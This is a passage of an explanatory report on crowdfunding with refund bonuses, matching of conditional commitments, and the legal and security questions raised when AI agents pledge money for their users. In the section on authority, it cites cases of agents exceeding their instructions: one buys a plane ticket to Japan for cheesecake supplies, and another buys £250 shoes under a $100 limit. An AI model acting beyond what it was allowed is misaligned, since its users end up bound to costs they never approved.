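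"Pivotal" here means that one student would have gained by covering the whole remaining gap alone. Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate by a statistically significant amount. In the earlier experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, bonuses raised the success rate from 30% to 60% when students could choose among several projects. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding*, Tabarrok's own summary of the 2021 work, gives rates of about 30% without bonuses and 50% to 60% with them. That 30% baseline is closer to the earlier experiment's than to the 43.5% in the 2021 paper.

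The argument for limiting bonuses to early pledges is that it gets people to pledge sooner. When any pledge could earn a bonus, students were willing to give but in no hurry. Many campaigns were still undecided in the last few seconds, and some failed because too many people had waited for somebody else. With an early bonus, students had pledged 234 of the 300 on average by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other two versions. In all three versions, a campaign was about 8% more likely to succeed for every ten seconds sooner that someone became pivotal.

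The difference in success rates between the two bonuses (60.5% and 67.0%) could easily be due to chance. The saving is more certain, as organisers paid out 40% less per campaign when the bonus covered only early pledges.

In theory organisers never pay these bonuses, but in the experiment they owed them whenever a campaign failed, which happened about 40% of the time with the general bonus and a third of the time with the early one. Tabarrok argues that bonuses still pay for themselves because more campaigns succeed. Assuming a project costs the organiser 273 to carry out and brings in at least 300, the average profit per campaign was 15.4 without bonuses and 16.4 with early bonuses, but only 3.1 with general ones. With a cost of 250, the early bonus raised the average profit from 25.4 to 31.8, but the margins of error are too wide to be confident that this gain is real.

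Contributors gained from early bonuses. After subtracting their payments and the organiser's bonuses, the average campaign produced a net benefit of 190 with early bonuses and 140 without bonuses. A platform could therefore reasonably pay for bonuses by charging successful campaigns. Cason and Zubrickas calculate that a 6% surcharge could be enough.

In every version, the success rate fell by about one percentage point with each round, as students learned to hold back their pledges until the final seconds. This is a concern for delegating pledges to AI agents, which could use that strategy from the start.

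The laboratory setting also favored the mechanism in some ways. Every project was worth funding, so the experiment couldn't show whether bonuses get bad projects funded. Participants were already sitting at a screen and could pledge with a click, whereas a busy household has more reason to ignore an offer. When an audience member at a talk asked why any student had ever declined to contribute, Tabarrok replied that students had real money at stake but little else to lose, according to the summary in the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*.

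### Large groups with unknown values

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about what a public good is worth to them, and concluded that no decentralised price system could provide such goods in the right amounts. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion. The challenge succeeds for a group of ten whose valuations of the good are known, but mostly fails for a large group whose valuations are private.

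Suppose each person's value for some good is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only that person knows it. Tabarrok worked out the price, bonus and threshold that would earn an entrepreneur the most, ignoring for now the cost of providing the good. The best contract leads people to pledge if they value the good at more than $50, and sets the threshold at half the group. It succeeds about half the time. The entrepreneur's expected revenue, after paying any bonuses, is

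$50 × (half the number of people) × (the chance that exactly half of them pledge)

The last term appears because a pledge gains its maker the good only when it is pivotal, meaning that the campaign would fail without it. If the campaign would have succeeded anyway, the pledger has paid for a good they would have received for free, and if it fails, they get only the bonus. When exactly half the group pledges, every pledge is pivotal, so each pledger is in effect buying the good. Tabarrok shows that all the entrepreneur's revenue comes from that possibility.

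The chance of landing on exactly half is the chance that *N* coin tosses split evenly, which is about 0.8 / √*N*.

| People | Total value of the good | Chance that exactly half pledge | Expected revenue | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | 8% | $200 | 4% |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | 0.8% | $2,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | 0.08% | $20,000 | 0.04% |

The profit in this example grows with the square root of the number of people, so a group a hundred times larger brings in only ten times as much. Tabarrok's paper mistakenly describes the profit as proportional to the number of people.

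*Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence* (Lattimer and Zubrickas, 2023) shows that when information is imperfect, refund bonuses don't change the revenue a project's developer can expect. Lattimer and Zubrickas take this as good news, because offering a bonus needn't cost the developer anything on average. But it also means that bonuses, however large, can't make up for the falling chance of being pivotal. Bonuses do help people settle on a good outcome when one is available.

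The problem extends beyond Tabarrok's contract. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied groups that must agree unanimously on a yes-or-no decision when each member's value is private and unrelated to the others'. As the group grows, the probability that it reaches an efficient "yes" falls to zero. They present this as a limit on the Coase theorem, and it is a serious difficulty for Krier's bargain between a factory and 10,000 residents. However fast their agents negotiate, each resident still gains by overstating the harm if the factory is paying, or understating it if the residents are.

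The result depends on the assumption that people's values for the good can be as low as zero. If an organiser knows that everyone values it at $50 or more, a unanimous contract at $49 each with a small bonus works in theory for a group of any size. A group of 10,000 would raise $490,000, but it would be hard to get all 10,000 people to reply.

### What agents would improve

Agents are well suited to answering letters. If reading and accepting an offer takes a cent's worth of time instead of a dollar's, a household that needed a 5% chance of success to bother with a plain assurance contract needs only 0.05%. An agent could also check every local campaign every day. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, note that some campaigns fail because the people who would value the project never hear of it. They propose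 paying contributors to refer their friends. Widespread use of agents might solve that problem without referrals, although it wouldn't help projects that people know about and don't want. When the paper appeared, 44% of the projects listed on Spacehive, a British platform for community projects, were being funded.

A harder question is whether agents could tell organisers what each user would pay. An agent that has read its user's insurance bill and seen photographs of the flooded hallway could probably estimate what a drain is worth to the user better than the user could. If every agent reported honestly, the organiser could charge each household a little less than the drain is worth to it, and the square-root problem would disappear. But when the price depends on the report, an agent acting for its user has the reason Samuelson identified to report a low figure. Better estimates help the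 user decide, but the organiser gets them only if the agents have a reason to share them.

The same tension appears when an agent decides whether to pledge. For a contract with a fixed price and bonus, pledging pays if

(chance of being pivotal × value) + (chance of failure × bonus) > (chance of success × price)

where the chances of failure and success are those that apply if the user pledges. Take the $400 drain, and say that an agent puts the chance that exactly seven others pledge at 25%, the chance that eight or nine do at 60%, and the chance of fewer at 15%. The left-hand side is $25 plus 75 cents, and the right-hand side is 85% of $50, or $42.50. The agent should abstain. If it had been gloomier, with a 40% chance of exactly seven, a 20% chance of eight or nine and a 40% chance of fewer, the left-hand side would be $42 and the right-hand side $30, and it should pledge.

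An agent that is good at forecasting will therefore be good at free riding. A person who isn't sure whether a campaign will succeed may pledge to be on the safe side, but an agent that can see eight other pledges won't if its only aim is to get its user the most money. The refund bonus gives it little reason to pledge, because the bonus is paid only if the campaign fails and the agent is confident that it will succeed. An early bonus has the same limitation, since it led the students to pledge sooner only because they didn't know whether the campaign would succeed.

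The forecasts also affect the result. If ten copies of one model all predict that the drain will go ahead without their own user's pledge, all ten abstain and it doesn't go ahead. The agents on the crowded road made much the same mistake. With a $5 bonus, identical agents that can't communicate can forecast each other's behavior consistently only if each pledges with a probability of about 77%, and the drain then fails to go ahead 43% of the time.

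Letting agents act in turn, with every decision visible, would avoid this. If the order is fixed and refusals are final, the first two agents can safely refuse. Each of the other eight is then pivotal, so they pledge, the drain gets built, and the first two keep the savings. If refusals aren't final, an agent that refused can still pledge later, so loyal agents would compete to hold out longest as the deadline approaches. The agents might do better to agree beforehand on who pays, or to attach individual terms to their pledges.

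### Pledging for the bonus

Agents could also look for campaigns that are likely to fail. Someone who has no use for the $400 drain but pledges anyway gains $5 if the campaign fails and loses $50 if it succeeds. Pledging makes money on average when the chance of success is below one in eleven. Few people would search for such bets, but an agent could go through thousands of campaigns overnight.

These bonus hunters take a risk because their pledges count towards funding the project. If eight agents each pledge to a hopeless project because they expect it to fail, their pledges fund it, and their users pay for something none of them wanted. Genuine neighbours can end up in the same position. An audience member at Tabarrok's talk raised the problem of unwanted projects being funded because people pledge for the bonus. Tabarrok agreed, suggested the name "force riders" and said the problem needed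 study.

Organisers would learn to be careful about which campaigns carry a bonus, and this might be useful in itself. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) modelled investors who can't easily tell good projects from bad. An entrepreneur with a weak project is more likely to end up paying the bonus, so offering one is a credible sign of confidence. In their experiment, entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with a bonus at more than three times the rate of projects without one. People who pledge only to collect the bonus would make it even more expensive to offer one on a weak project. The model discourages such pledges by keeping the bonus below the return on a good project. However, identity checks would be needed to stop one person from pledging under several names and keeping the total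 just short of the threshold.

How often agents would free ride depends a good deal on what their users tell them. In the 2021 experiment, fewer than one student in ten gave nothing to a typical campaign with a bonus, although in most successful campaigns someone could have given less without making the campaign fail, but only with luck or good timing. In failed campaigns without a bonus, more than one in five gave nothing. Many of the students seem to have been willing to pay a share as long as others did. A user who feels the same way can instruct an agent to pledge a fair share whenever enough others have, and a loyal agent would do so even when staying out could have saved the user $50.

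## How agents can match many people's conditional commitments

A user who will pay a fair share once enough others do has to say how many is enough, and people will give different answers. An assurance contract sets one threshold for everybody. Each person could instead state their own terms, and a computer could work out which promises can all take effect together.

### Six people and a ditch

Suppose six people might spend Saturday clearing a ditch. Ann and Bob will each come if at least two others do. Cath and Dan each want at least three others, and Eve wants all five others. Fay wants six others, but there are only five, so she is in effect declining.

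Agents can find out who should go by starting with all six people and crossing off anyone whose condition fails. Each person has five others, which isn't enough for Fay, so Fay comes off. The remaining five each have four others, which isn't enough for Eve. That leaves Ann, Bob, Cath and Dan with three others each, which is enough for all of them.

If the list instead starts empty, it stays empty, because Ann and Bob are each waiting for two others and Cath and Dan are each waiting for three. An empty list breaks nobody's conditions either, so four willing people could stay at home indefinitely.

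An organiser using an ordinary assurance contract would have to guess the right threshold. If the contract took effect at three people, Cath and Dan wouldn't sign, because they might end up with only two others. At five, Eve wouldn't sign, so the contract would fall one short. At six, Eve would sign but Fay wouldn't, so it would again fall one short. Only a threshold of four works. If people state their own terms instead, the organiser doesn't have to guess. The right number is the largest *k* such that at least *k* people would join if *k* − 1 others did, and a computer can find it almost instantly, even for a million people.

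### The general rule

Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, calls each person's terms a conditional commitment function. For every combination of things the others might do, it gives the most that this person agrees to do. Write aᵢ for the action of person *i*, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else, and cᵢ for *i*'s function. A set of actions a* is acceptable if, for every person,

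aᵢ* ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ*)

The procedure finds the largest set of actions in which nobody has to do more than they agreed to, given what the others are doing, and binds everyone to it. Cath's commitment is a function that equals 1 (come) if at least three others come and 0 otherwise. For money, the function might equal $20 if the neighbours raise $200 and $50 if they raise $600.

Under Heitzig's rule, the functions must never fall as others do more. Without this rule, there may be no outcome that fits everyone's commitments. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of a person who will go on holiday only if a friend goes, while the friend will go only if that person stays at home. If each will go only if the other does, two outcomes fit: both go, or neither does. Choosing the largest set of actions settles which one applies. There is always a single largest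 set. If two sets of actions are both acceptable, giving each person the larger of their two actions is acceptable too, because everyone else is doing at least as much as before.

This restriction prevents a loyal agent from making some pledges that would save its user money. Without it, an agent aiming only to save money would pledge to the $400 drain only if exactly seven others did. Under the restriction, an agent that will pay alongside seven others must also be willing to pay alongside eight. It can still refuse altogether, or ask for more than its user needs.

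People can also trade different kinds of action. Heitzig gives the example of the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn, which took a long time to prepare and at which governments made at least 22 separate demands of one another. Eight conditions would have produced the same deal. The United States would cut oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would do so if Germany stimulated growth, and Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs. Britain's commitment depended on Japan's, Japan's on Canada's, and Canada's on that of the United States. Because these commitments form a loop, none of the governments could safely have gone first, but all the promises can take effect at once. Heitzig already knew the final deal, whereas the negotiators first had to find out what was on offer.

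### Promises, contracts and programs

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need several parties' consent. Either kind can be unconditional or depend on what others do. For the two households on the lake:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | "I will haul my rubbish." | "I will haul mine if you haul yours." |
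| **Multilateral** | Both sign a contract to haul | Both sign a contract to haul in any month when the landfill is free |

An unconditional promise can be enough in a stag hunt, as when a large shop commits itself to a new development and gives smaller shops a reason to follow. On the lake, an unconditional promise to haul backfires, because the neighbour still does best by dumping. If one household instead commits to haul only if its neighbour does, the neighbour gets 3 for hauling and 1 for dumping. Dafoe and colleagues consider unilateral conditional commitments much more powerful than unconditional ones, but harder to construct because they bind someone to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

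Several unilateral conditional promises can add up to a multilateral agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same. The compact inspired Heitzig's mechanism.

A single contract for the whole group is simpler than individual terms. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies contracts under which signatories give something up if they fail to cooperate. If the contract takes effect only once everyone has signed, signing is a dominant strategy. But one absentee then blocks the whole group, as with the ten-household drain. Individual terms avoid this when the others don't need everyone, as when Eve and Fay stayed at home and the other four still cleared the ditch.

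A commitment can also depend on how the other party makes its decisions. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player submit a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example. Adapted to the lake, it is "if the other program is identical to this one, haul; otherwise, dump". If both households submit it, both haul and get 3. A household that submits anything else makes its neighbour dump, so it gets at most 1. Neither household can gain by changing only its own program, a situation Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

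The example is fragile because two programs with the same purpose that differ by a comma would dump on each other. AI agents are also far harder to compare than a few lines of code, because their behaviour depends on a huge model and on instructions their users may want to keep private. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could become much better at making their inner workings legible to one another. Conditional commitment functions don't need nearly as much transparency. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, describe the resulting equilibria as program equilibria between programs of one restricted kind. For example, anyone can read and check the program "Cath will come if at least three others do" without looking inside Cath's agent.

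### Which deals are stable

In a laboratory game that illustrates the theory's prediction, each of five people has 10 points and can keep them or put them into a project. Each contribution gives all five people, including the contributor, 6 points.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
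| 5 | 30 | – |

Without commitments, a person always ends up with 4 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. Suppose instead that each person can say "I will contribute if at least this many others do", and a computer finds the largest set of contributors whose conditions are all met. Heitzig proves that an outcome can then be a Nash equilibrium exactly when it leaves nobody worse off than having no deal. In this game, any number of contributors except one meets that test. Zero also meets it, so being able to make conditional promises doesn't guarantee that anyone will cooperate.

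The prediction is more precise if people can change their terms together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can jointly change its terms in a way that benefits every member. The core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by acting alone, if everyone outside the group contributed nothing extra. Heitzig's main theorem is that the strong Nash equilibria of the commitment game produce exactly the core outcomes.

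In the five-person game, the core consists of the outcomes with four or five contributors. If only three contribute, all five would prefer that everyone contribute, since each would get 30 instead of 18 or 28. If four contribute, the fifth gets 34 and has no reason to join, and the other four can't all get more than 24 without the fifth. The theorem therefore rules out wasteful outcomes but still allows one person to free ride.

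The theorem assumes that each person would rather do less and never minds others doing more. It also assumes that promises are binding. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated groups of five whose members could commit and then break their word. Without fines or rewards, commitments changed the level of cooperation at only one of the thresholds they tried. In some games the core is empty, so no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig proves that this can't happen if, for example, each person's benefit rises in proportion to the total contributed.

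Nor does the core always contain the outcome with the highest total welfare. In Heitzig's example of three countries cutting emissions, the best plan in total requires the country least harmed by climate change to cut 9 units, when it would cut only 2 if acting alone. Its welfare falls from 5.5 to zero. (Heitzig writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could still sustain this plan, but it can't, because that country would do better by offering nothing.)

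### How people used conditional offers

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, ran the five-person game at Heidelberg University with 195 people, mostly students, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups. In some groups, members chose whether to contribute. In the others, each member picked a condition, from "contribute in any case" to "contribute in no case", and the computer carried out the largest set of contributions that met everyone's conditions.

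| Contribution rate in the last ten rounds | Simple choice | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Each person has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and only they know | 53% | 81% |

The lower row counts only people who stood to benefit, because the others nearly always refused. Both differences were statistically significant, although there were only 7 to 12 groups of each kind. When everyone benefited, the two methods did about equally well in the early rounds. Simple contributions then declined, as they usually do in such experiments, while conditional ones didn't.

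When everyone benefited, every group with conditional offers had four or five contributors in each of the last four rounds. With private values, about three-quarters of outcomes were efficient, and contributions slumped at the end. Reischmann reports that some participants tried to free ride on a working agreement, causing it to collapse.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) presents this method and predicts that every stable outcome will be efficient if people respond sensibly to the last round and choose only terms that can't leave them worse off than they are now. In the 2015 data, only about half of participants' choices met both requirements. Still, 14 of the 20 groups each settled on a single outcome, which was efficient in every case.

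Gürdal and colleagues tested a simpler offer, a promise to contribute a set amount if everybody else makes the same promise. When no subgroup could improve on the deal, almost all groups used it and kept cooperating. When the deal allowed only an inefficient outcome, people used it much less and cooperation fell.

### Moving from a poor deal to a better one

Suppose three people in the five-person game contribute on the condition that at least two others do, and the remaining two refuse. Each contributor gets 18 and each refuser 28. Either refuser can switch to "I will contribute if all four others do" without risk, because the promise takes effect only if everyone contributes, and then each person gets 30. If both switch, all five contribute. If only one person refuses, they have no such reason to switch, because they get 34 by refusing and would get 30 by contributing.

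*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) builds this kind of step into the rules. Everyone submits two offers each round, so that one can preserve the current deal while the other proposes something better. If the better offers match, the group may move to them. After each round, the computer resets both of each person's offers to the deal just reached and shows everyone only these reset offers, so nobody learns what else the others were prepared to give. Oechssler proves that this leads to an outcome that can't be improved for one person without hurting another, even if nobody knows anyone else's preferences. The process may be slow, and the proof assumes that people look only at the last round and never risk ending up worse off.

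Heitzig shows that one round can be enough if everybody is generous. Each person in turn looks at the others' offers, finds the outcome they like best, and offers as much as they can without ending up worse off than in that outcome. But someone who went early would later see that they could have got more by offering less. For people who hold something back, Heitzig proves only that if the process settles, it settles in the core. In 100 simulated runs with three countries, nearly all got close to the core within 30 rounds.

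Simulated agents that learned by trial and error did less well. In a test by Heitzig and colleagues, two regions chose how far to cut emissions. Their combined payoff would have been 1.442 without commitments and 1.496 at best. With conditional commitments, the agents reached about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two. Results in a more detailed model of the climate and economy were mixed and inconclusive. Heitzig and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithm, which the organisers of a competition had supplied.

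Part of the difficulty came from always choosing the largest set. While exploring, agents sometimes committed to cutting emissions by more than was good for them. To undo this, an agent had to add a lower offer, which made no difference at first, and then withdraw the higher one. If it withdrew the higher offer first, the deal could collapse. Letting agents rank their offers helped somewhat when there were few of them. An agent that can read the rules might work out the right order for itself, so these results are better evidence about simple learning algorithms than about agents built on today's language models.

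### What an agent adds

Few people could write down a full conditional commitment function. If each of the six people can either come or stay at home, and conditions can depend on exactly who else comes, each person has 7,581 possible rules to choose from, even excluding rules under which they would come with some group but stay at home if more people joined it. If people can only set a minimum number of others who must come, there are seven rules, including never coming. Oechssler's theory uses totals partly because detailed lists of who must do what would be unwieldy for people. An agent could write such a list after asking its user a few questions. It might learn that its user would come with just one neighbour if that neighbour had a truck, or wouldn't come at all without someone who knew how deep the ditch was.

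Agents could also revise their offers much faster. Twenty rounds in Heidelberg took up to an hour, including instructions, but agents could run hundreds in minutes, which would largely solve the problem of slow convergence. However, people in the experiment earned points in every round. If only the last of several hundred rounds counts, agents have little to lose by making stingy offers until then, much as the students in the crowdfunding experiment learned to hold back until the final seconds.

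Keeping track of many offers matters most when circumstances change. Heitzig and colleagues imagine four countries. Country A will make half of the world's emissions cuts, up to 10 units, and B, C and D will each cut 8 units if the total is at least 30. Together they cut 34. If D drops out, the total falls to 26, so B and C drop out too. Country A then has nothing to match, and no country cuts emissions. If the countries' offers rose gradually with the total, one country's recession could reduce everyone's cuts a little without ending them. People tend to state simple cut-offs, but an agent could turn them into a gradual scale and update it whenever its user's finances changed.

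### Overstating one's terms

Matching works best when people state the terms they would really accept, but they may gain by holding out for better ones. Suppose two neighbours want a fence that costs $100 and is worth $80 to each. If one offers to pay $30 provided the other pays $70, the other gains $10 by agreeing, and the first gains $50. If both refuse to pay more than $30, they raise only $60 and the fence isn't built. An agent told to get the best price has a strong reason to offer only $30, and the other neighbour's agent has the same incentive.

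*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites an earlier experiment in which people bargained with AI agents. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, reached a deal less often than one that imitated people.

In larger groups, one person's exaggeration can cause others to drop out. Suppose Dan is willing to clear the ditch with three others but asks for four, hoping to bring Eve along. Fay and Eve come off the list as before, and now Dan does too, because he has only three others. That leaves Cath with two others, so she comes off, and then Ann and Bob have only each other, which is too few for either of them. Nobody goes, although all four would have been happy with the original plan.

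Asking for more than you need can also be sensible. In the five-person game, anyone who cares only about points should accept a deal with just one other contributor, because it pays them 12 points and no deal pays 10. If all five set that condition, they all contribute and get 30 each. But one of them could then refuse and get 34, leaving the others with 24 each. If each instead insists on all four others contributing, anyone who refuses cuts their own payoff from 30 to 10. The tougher condition protects the group from free riders, but it also means that one person's mistake or absence ends the deal. A matching service can't easily distinguish this caution from an attempt to shift the burden.

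Agents can also shift the outcome by committing early. Heitzig and colleagues expect that countries able to pass laws quickly might gain by committing first and setting the agenda. Agents can commit in milliseconds, and a neighbour's agent that promises $30 or nothing before anyone else commits is close to making a threat. Oechssler's proof doesn't remove this danger, because it assumes that people don't bargain strategically. Mailath and Postlewaite showed that in large groups where each person's valuation is private, strategic behaviour can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone.

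One way to discourage exaggeration is to make people who ask more of others give more themselves. Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker tried such a rule in a fundraiser for Ukraine called "Your contribution squared". Each donor promised to give some number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much. Someone who promised €50 would give only if 50 people promised €50 or more, and could raise that requirement to 100 people only by promising €100. The appeal raised more than €60,000, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the donors would have given anyway.

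## What makes an agent's pledge binding

Matching conditional promises only helps if people keep them. In the earlier example, a $400 drain goes ahead if eight of the ten households on a street pledge $50 each. Gita, who lives there, tells her AI agent to contribute if the plan looks sensible. For her instruction to help produce a working drain, the agent needs permission to commit her money, and her neighbours need to know that she is a real person and has pledged only once. Somebody also has to hold the $50, check the work and settle any dispute about it.

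### What the user has allowed

Gita's instruction is too vague. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats an example in which someone asks an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. A usable instruction would specify the project, the most Gita will pay, how many others must join and when the offer expires.

The spending cap has to cover what the agent has promised as well as what it has spent. If Gita's agent pledges $50 to each of 40 campaigns, and each has a one-in-four chance of success, she can expect to pay $500, but she would owe $2,000 if they all succeeded. An expiry date protects her from a promise that takes effect two years later, after she has moved away. The pledge shouldn't expire before the campaign's deadline, or her neighbours will be counting on money that may lapse before the campaign succeeds.

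Gita's neighbours also need proof that her agent is authorised to pledge $50. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols that tell third parties how far an agent's authority extends. The proof should show permission for that one pledge only, because if the organiser can see that Gita would have gone up to $90, the organiser may raise the price.

The right to withdraw is more troublesome. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, the principal (the person the agent acts for) can revoke the agent's authority. Gita should be able to stop her agent from making new pledges, but if she can also cancel old ones whenever she likes, they are worth very little to anyone else.

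Suppose each of the two households on the lake promises to haul its rubbish if the other does, and either can withdraw at any time without penalty. One household could wait until its neighbour has driven to the landfill, then withdraw and dump its own rubbish. It would get 5 and the neighbour would get 0. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't make the trip, so the conditional commitment is cheap talk again.

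On Gita's street, the temptation to withdraw arises when nine households have pledged and the drain needs only eight. Nine agents, each loyal to its own household, could all notice the spare pledge within the same second. If two withdraw at once, only seven pledges remain and the street floods.

The simplest rule is to allow withdrawal until the campaign reaches its threshold and not afterwards. A campaign with a refund bonus needs a stricter rule, because an agent could pledge to hopeless projects to collect the $5 and withdraw whenever one came close to succeeding. Paying the bonus only on pledges that were final from the start would prevent this.

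A late confirmation step has much the same effect as a right to withdraw. If exactly eight households have pledged and each has a 95% chance of tapping "approve" in time, all eight will approve only 66% of the time. Users should therefore approve the terms before the agent posts the pledge.

### When the law holds the user to it

An AI agent is probably not an agent legally. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that a legal agent must agree to act under the principal's control, which software doesn't do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law. But this doesn't release Gita from her pledge, because the law can treat the software as her tool and hold her to what it does.

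In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, concludes that responsibility seems to default to the user. The result is similar under English law. According to Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, an AI system can't be a party to a contract, so its agreements are treated as those of whoever deployed it.

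Other countries can enact a model law on automated contracting that the United Nations adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). The law, written by the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, attributes an automated system's action to the person using it unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this attribution. A party also cannot escape a contract merely because its terms are in computer code or no human reviewed it.

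Agents that exceed their instructions cause more difficulty. In Proskauer's example, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. The user may well owe the shop the money and then have to pursue the agent's developer, whose terms of service probably disclaim responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that where ordinary agency law applies, principals who want to escape a deal typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. The second argument can fail if the principal led the other side to believe that the agent had authority and the other side reasonably relied on that belief.

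Several rules would free users from the consequences of some mistakes. An optional article of the UN model law stops the other party from relying on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that individuals in the United States may avoid an automated transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform, goes further in model rules it published in May 2025. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes a rule that limits a consumer's responsibility when a digital assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried that this might be unfair to traders, and a European Commission official warned that some of the rules could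 hold back innovation.

The objection about fairness is stronger for collective pledges than for shopping. In consumer law, the other party is usually a business, which can spread the cost of a few cancelled orders. Gita's neighbours are relying on her pledge, so a rule that frees her from a faulty agent's promise could leave seven other consumers without a drain. It would be better to keep the pledge binding and give her a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

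It is less clear whether the small print binds the user. National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) finds that American courts enforce online terms when users get reasonably conspicuous notice and clearly show their assent. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the British law firm Cripps, observes that an agent may accept terms without asking its user for explicit consent. Even a bold notice does not inform a user who never sees the page, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether showing it to the agent is enough.

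A more basic problem is that English and American courts generally don't enforce a bare promise to make a gift. The contract should therefore have each household make its promise in exchange for the others' promises. Standard terms could settle this and many other points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of such terms for businesses, though the May version was still a working draft.

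### Neighbours who don't exist

A threshold is met once there are enough pledges, and software can supply as many fake names as anyone wants. Pledges of money are expensive to fake, however. If five real households have pledged to the drain, a contractor who wants the job could invent three more, but would have to put in $150 to release the $250 from the real households.

Fake pledges to act are very easy to make. For example, Cath might pledge to help clear a ditch if at least three others come. An organiser could sign up three people who don't exist, and Cath would turn up to find nobody there. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) consider software agents more susceptible to it than people, and think relying on identity checks to prevent collusion among them is impractical.

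Organisers have three main defences, and each protects against something different.

| Defence | What it shows | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood, such as an iris scan that gives each human one anonymous credential | A different human stands behind each pledge | Buy or borrow other people's credentials |
| An account verified against an address, bank or employer | The person lives on the street or works at the firm | Steal or buy accounts |
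| A deposit | Somebody has put money at risk | Pay for as many names as the result is worth |

Verified accounts work well for a drain, since the organiser can accept one pledge per address. They work less well for a tenants' campaign if the landlord might see the list. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes credentials that link each agent to an accountable person or company, probably through an anonymous identifier. That could keep tenants' names from the landlord, as long as whoever issued the credentials kept the key to the identifiers safe.

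Deposits are a weak safeguard against fake signatories when people pledge to hold back. Suppose job applicants agree to send no more than 20 applications each, once 500 of them have signed. A fake applicant sends none, so they keep the promise and get the deposit back. At 5% interest, tying up a $50 deposit for a week costs about five cents. Anyone with $10,000 could therefore add 200 fake applicants for about $10, and the 300 real ones would be bound by a deal that most of their rivals never joined. The organiser has to check that each signatory is really applying for jobs, perhaps by asking for a job-board account with a history of applications.

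### Who holds the money

In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. A bank or crowdfunding site could hold Gita's $50 this way. The arrangement works as long as the holder is honest, stays solvent and counts the pledges correctly.

A smart contract gives the job to a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single participant can change the rules. The drain would need only a short program that pays the contractor if the balance reaches $400 by Friday and otherwise returns everyone's money. Sun and colleagues point to studies in which such devices have coordinated trading software against determined opponents, with between several million and several billion dollars at stake.

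Cryptography can also keep pledges secret until the deadline. Gita's agent combines her pledge with a random number, scrambles the two and publishes the result, which nobody can read. After the deadline the agent publishes the pledge and the random number, and anyone can repeat the scrambling to confirm that the pledge hasn't changed. The secrecy stops agents from waiting to see whether eight others have already pledged. However, if the outcome doesn't suit Gita, her agent can withdraw without penalty by refusing to reveal her pledge. The method therefore needs a deposit that the agent loses if it doesn't reveal the pledge.

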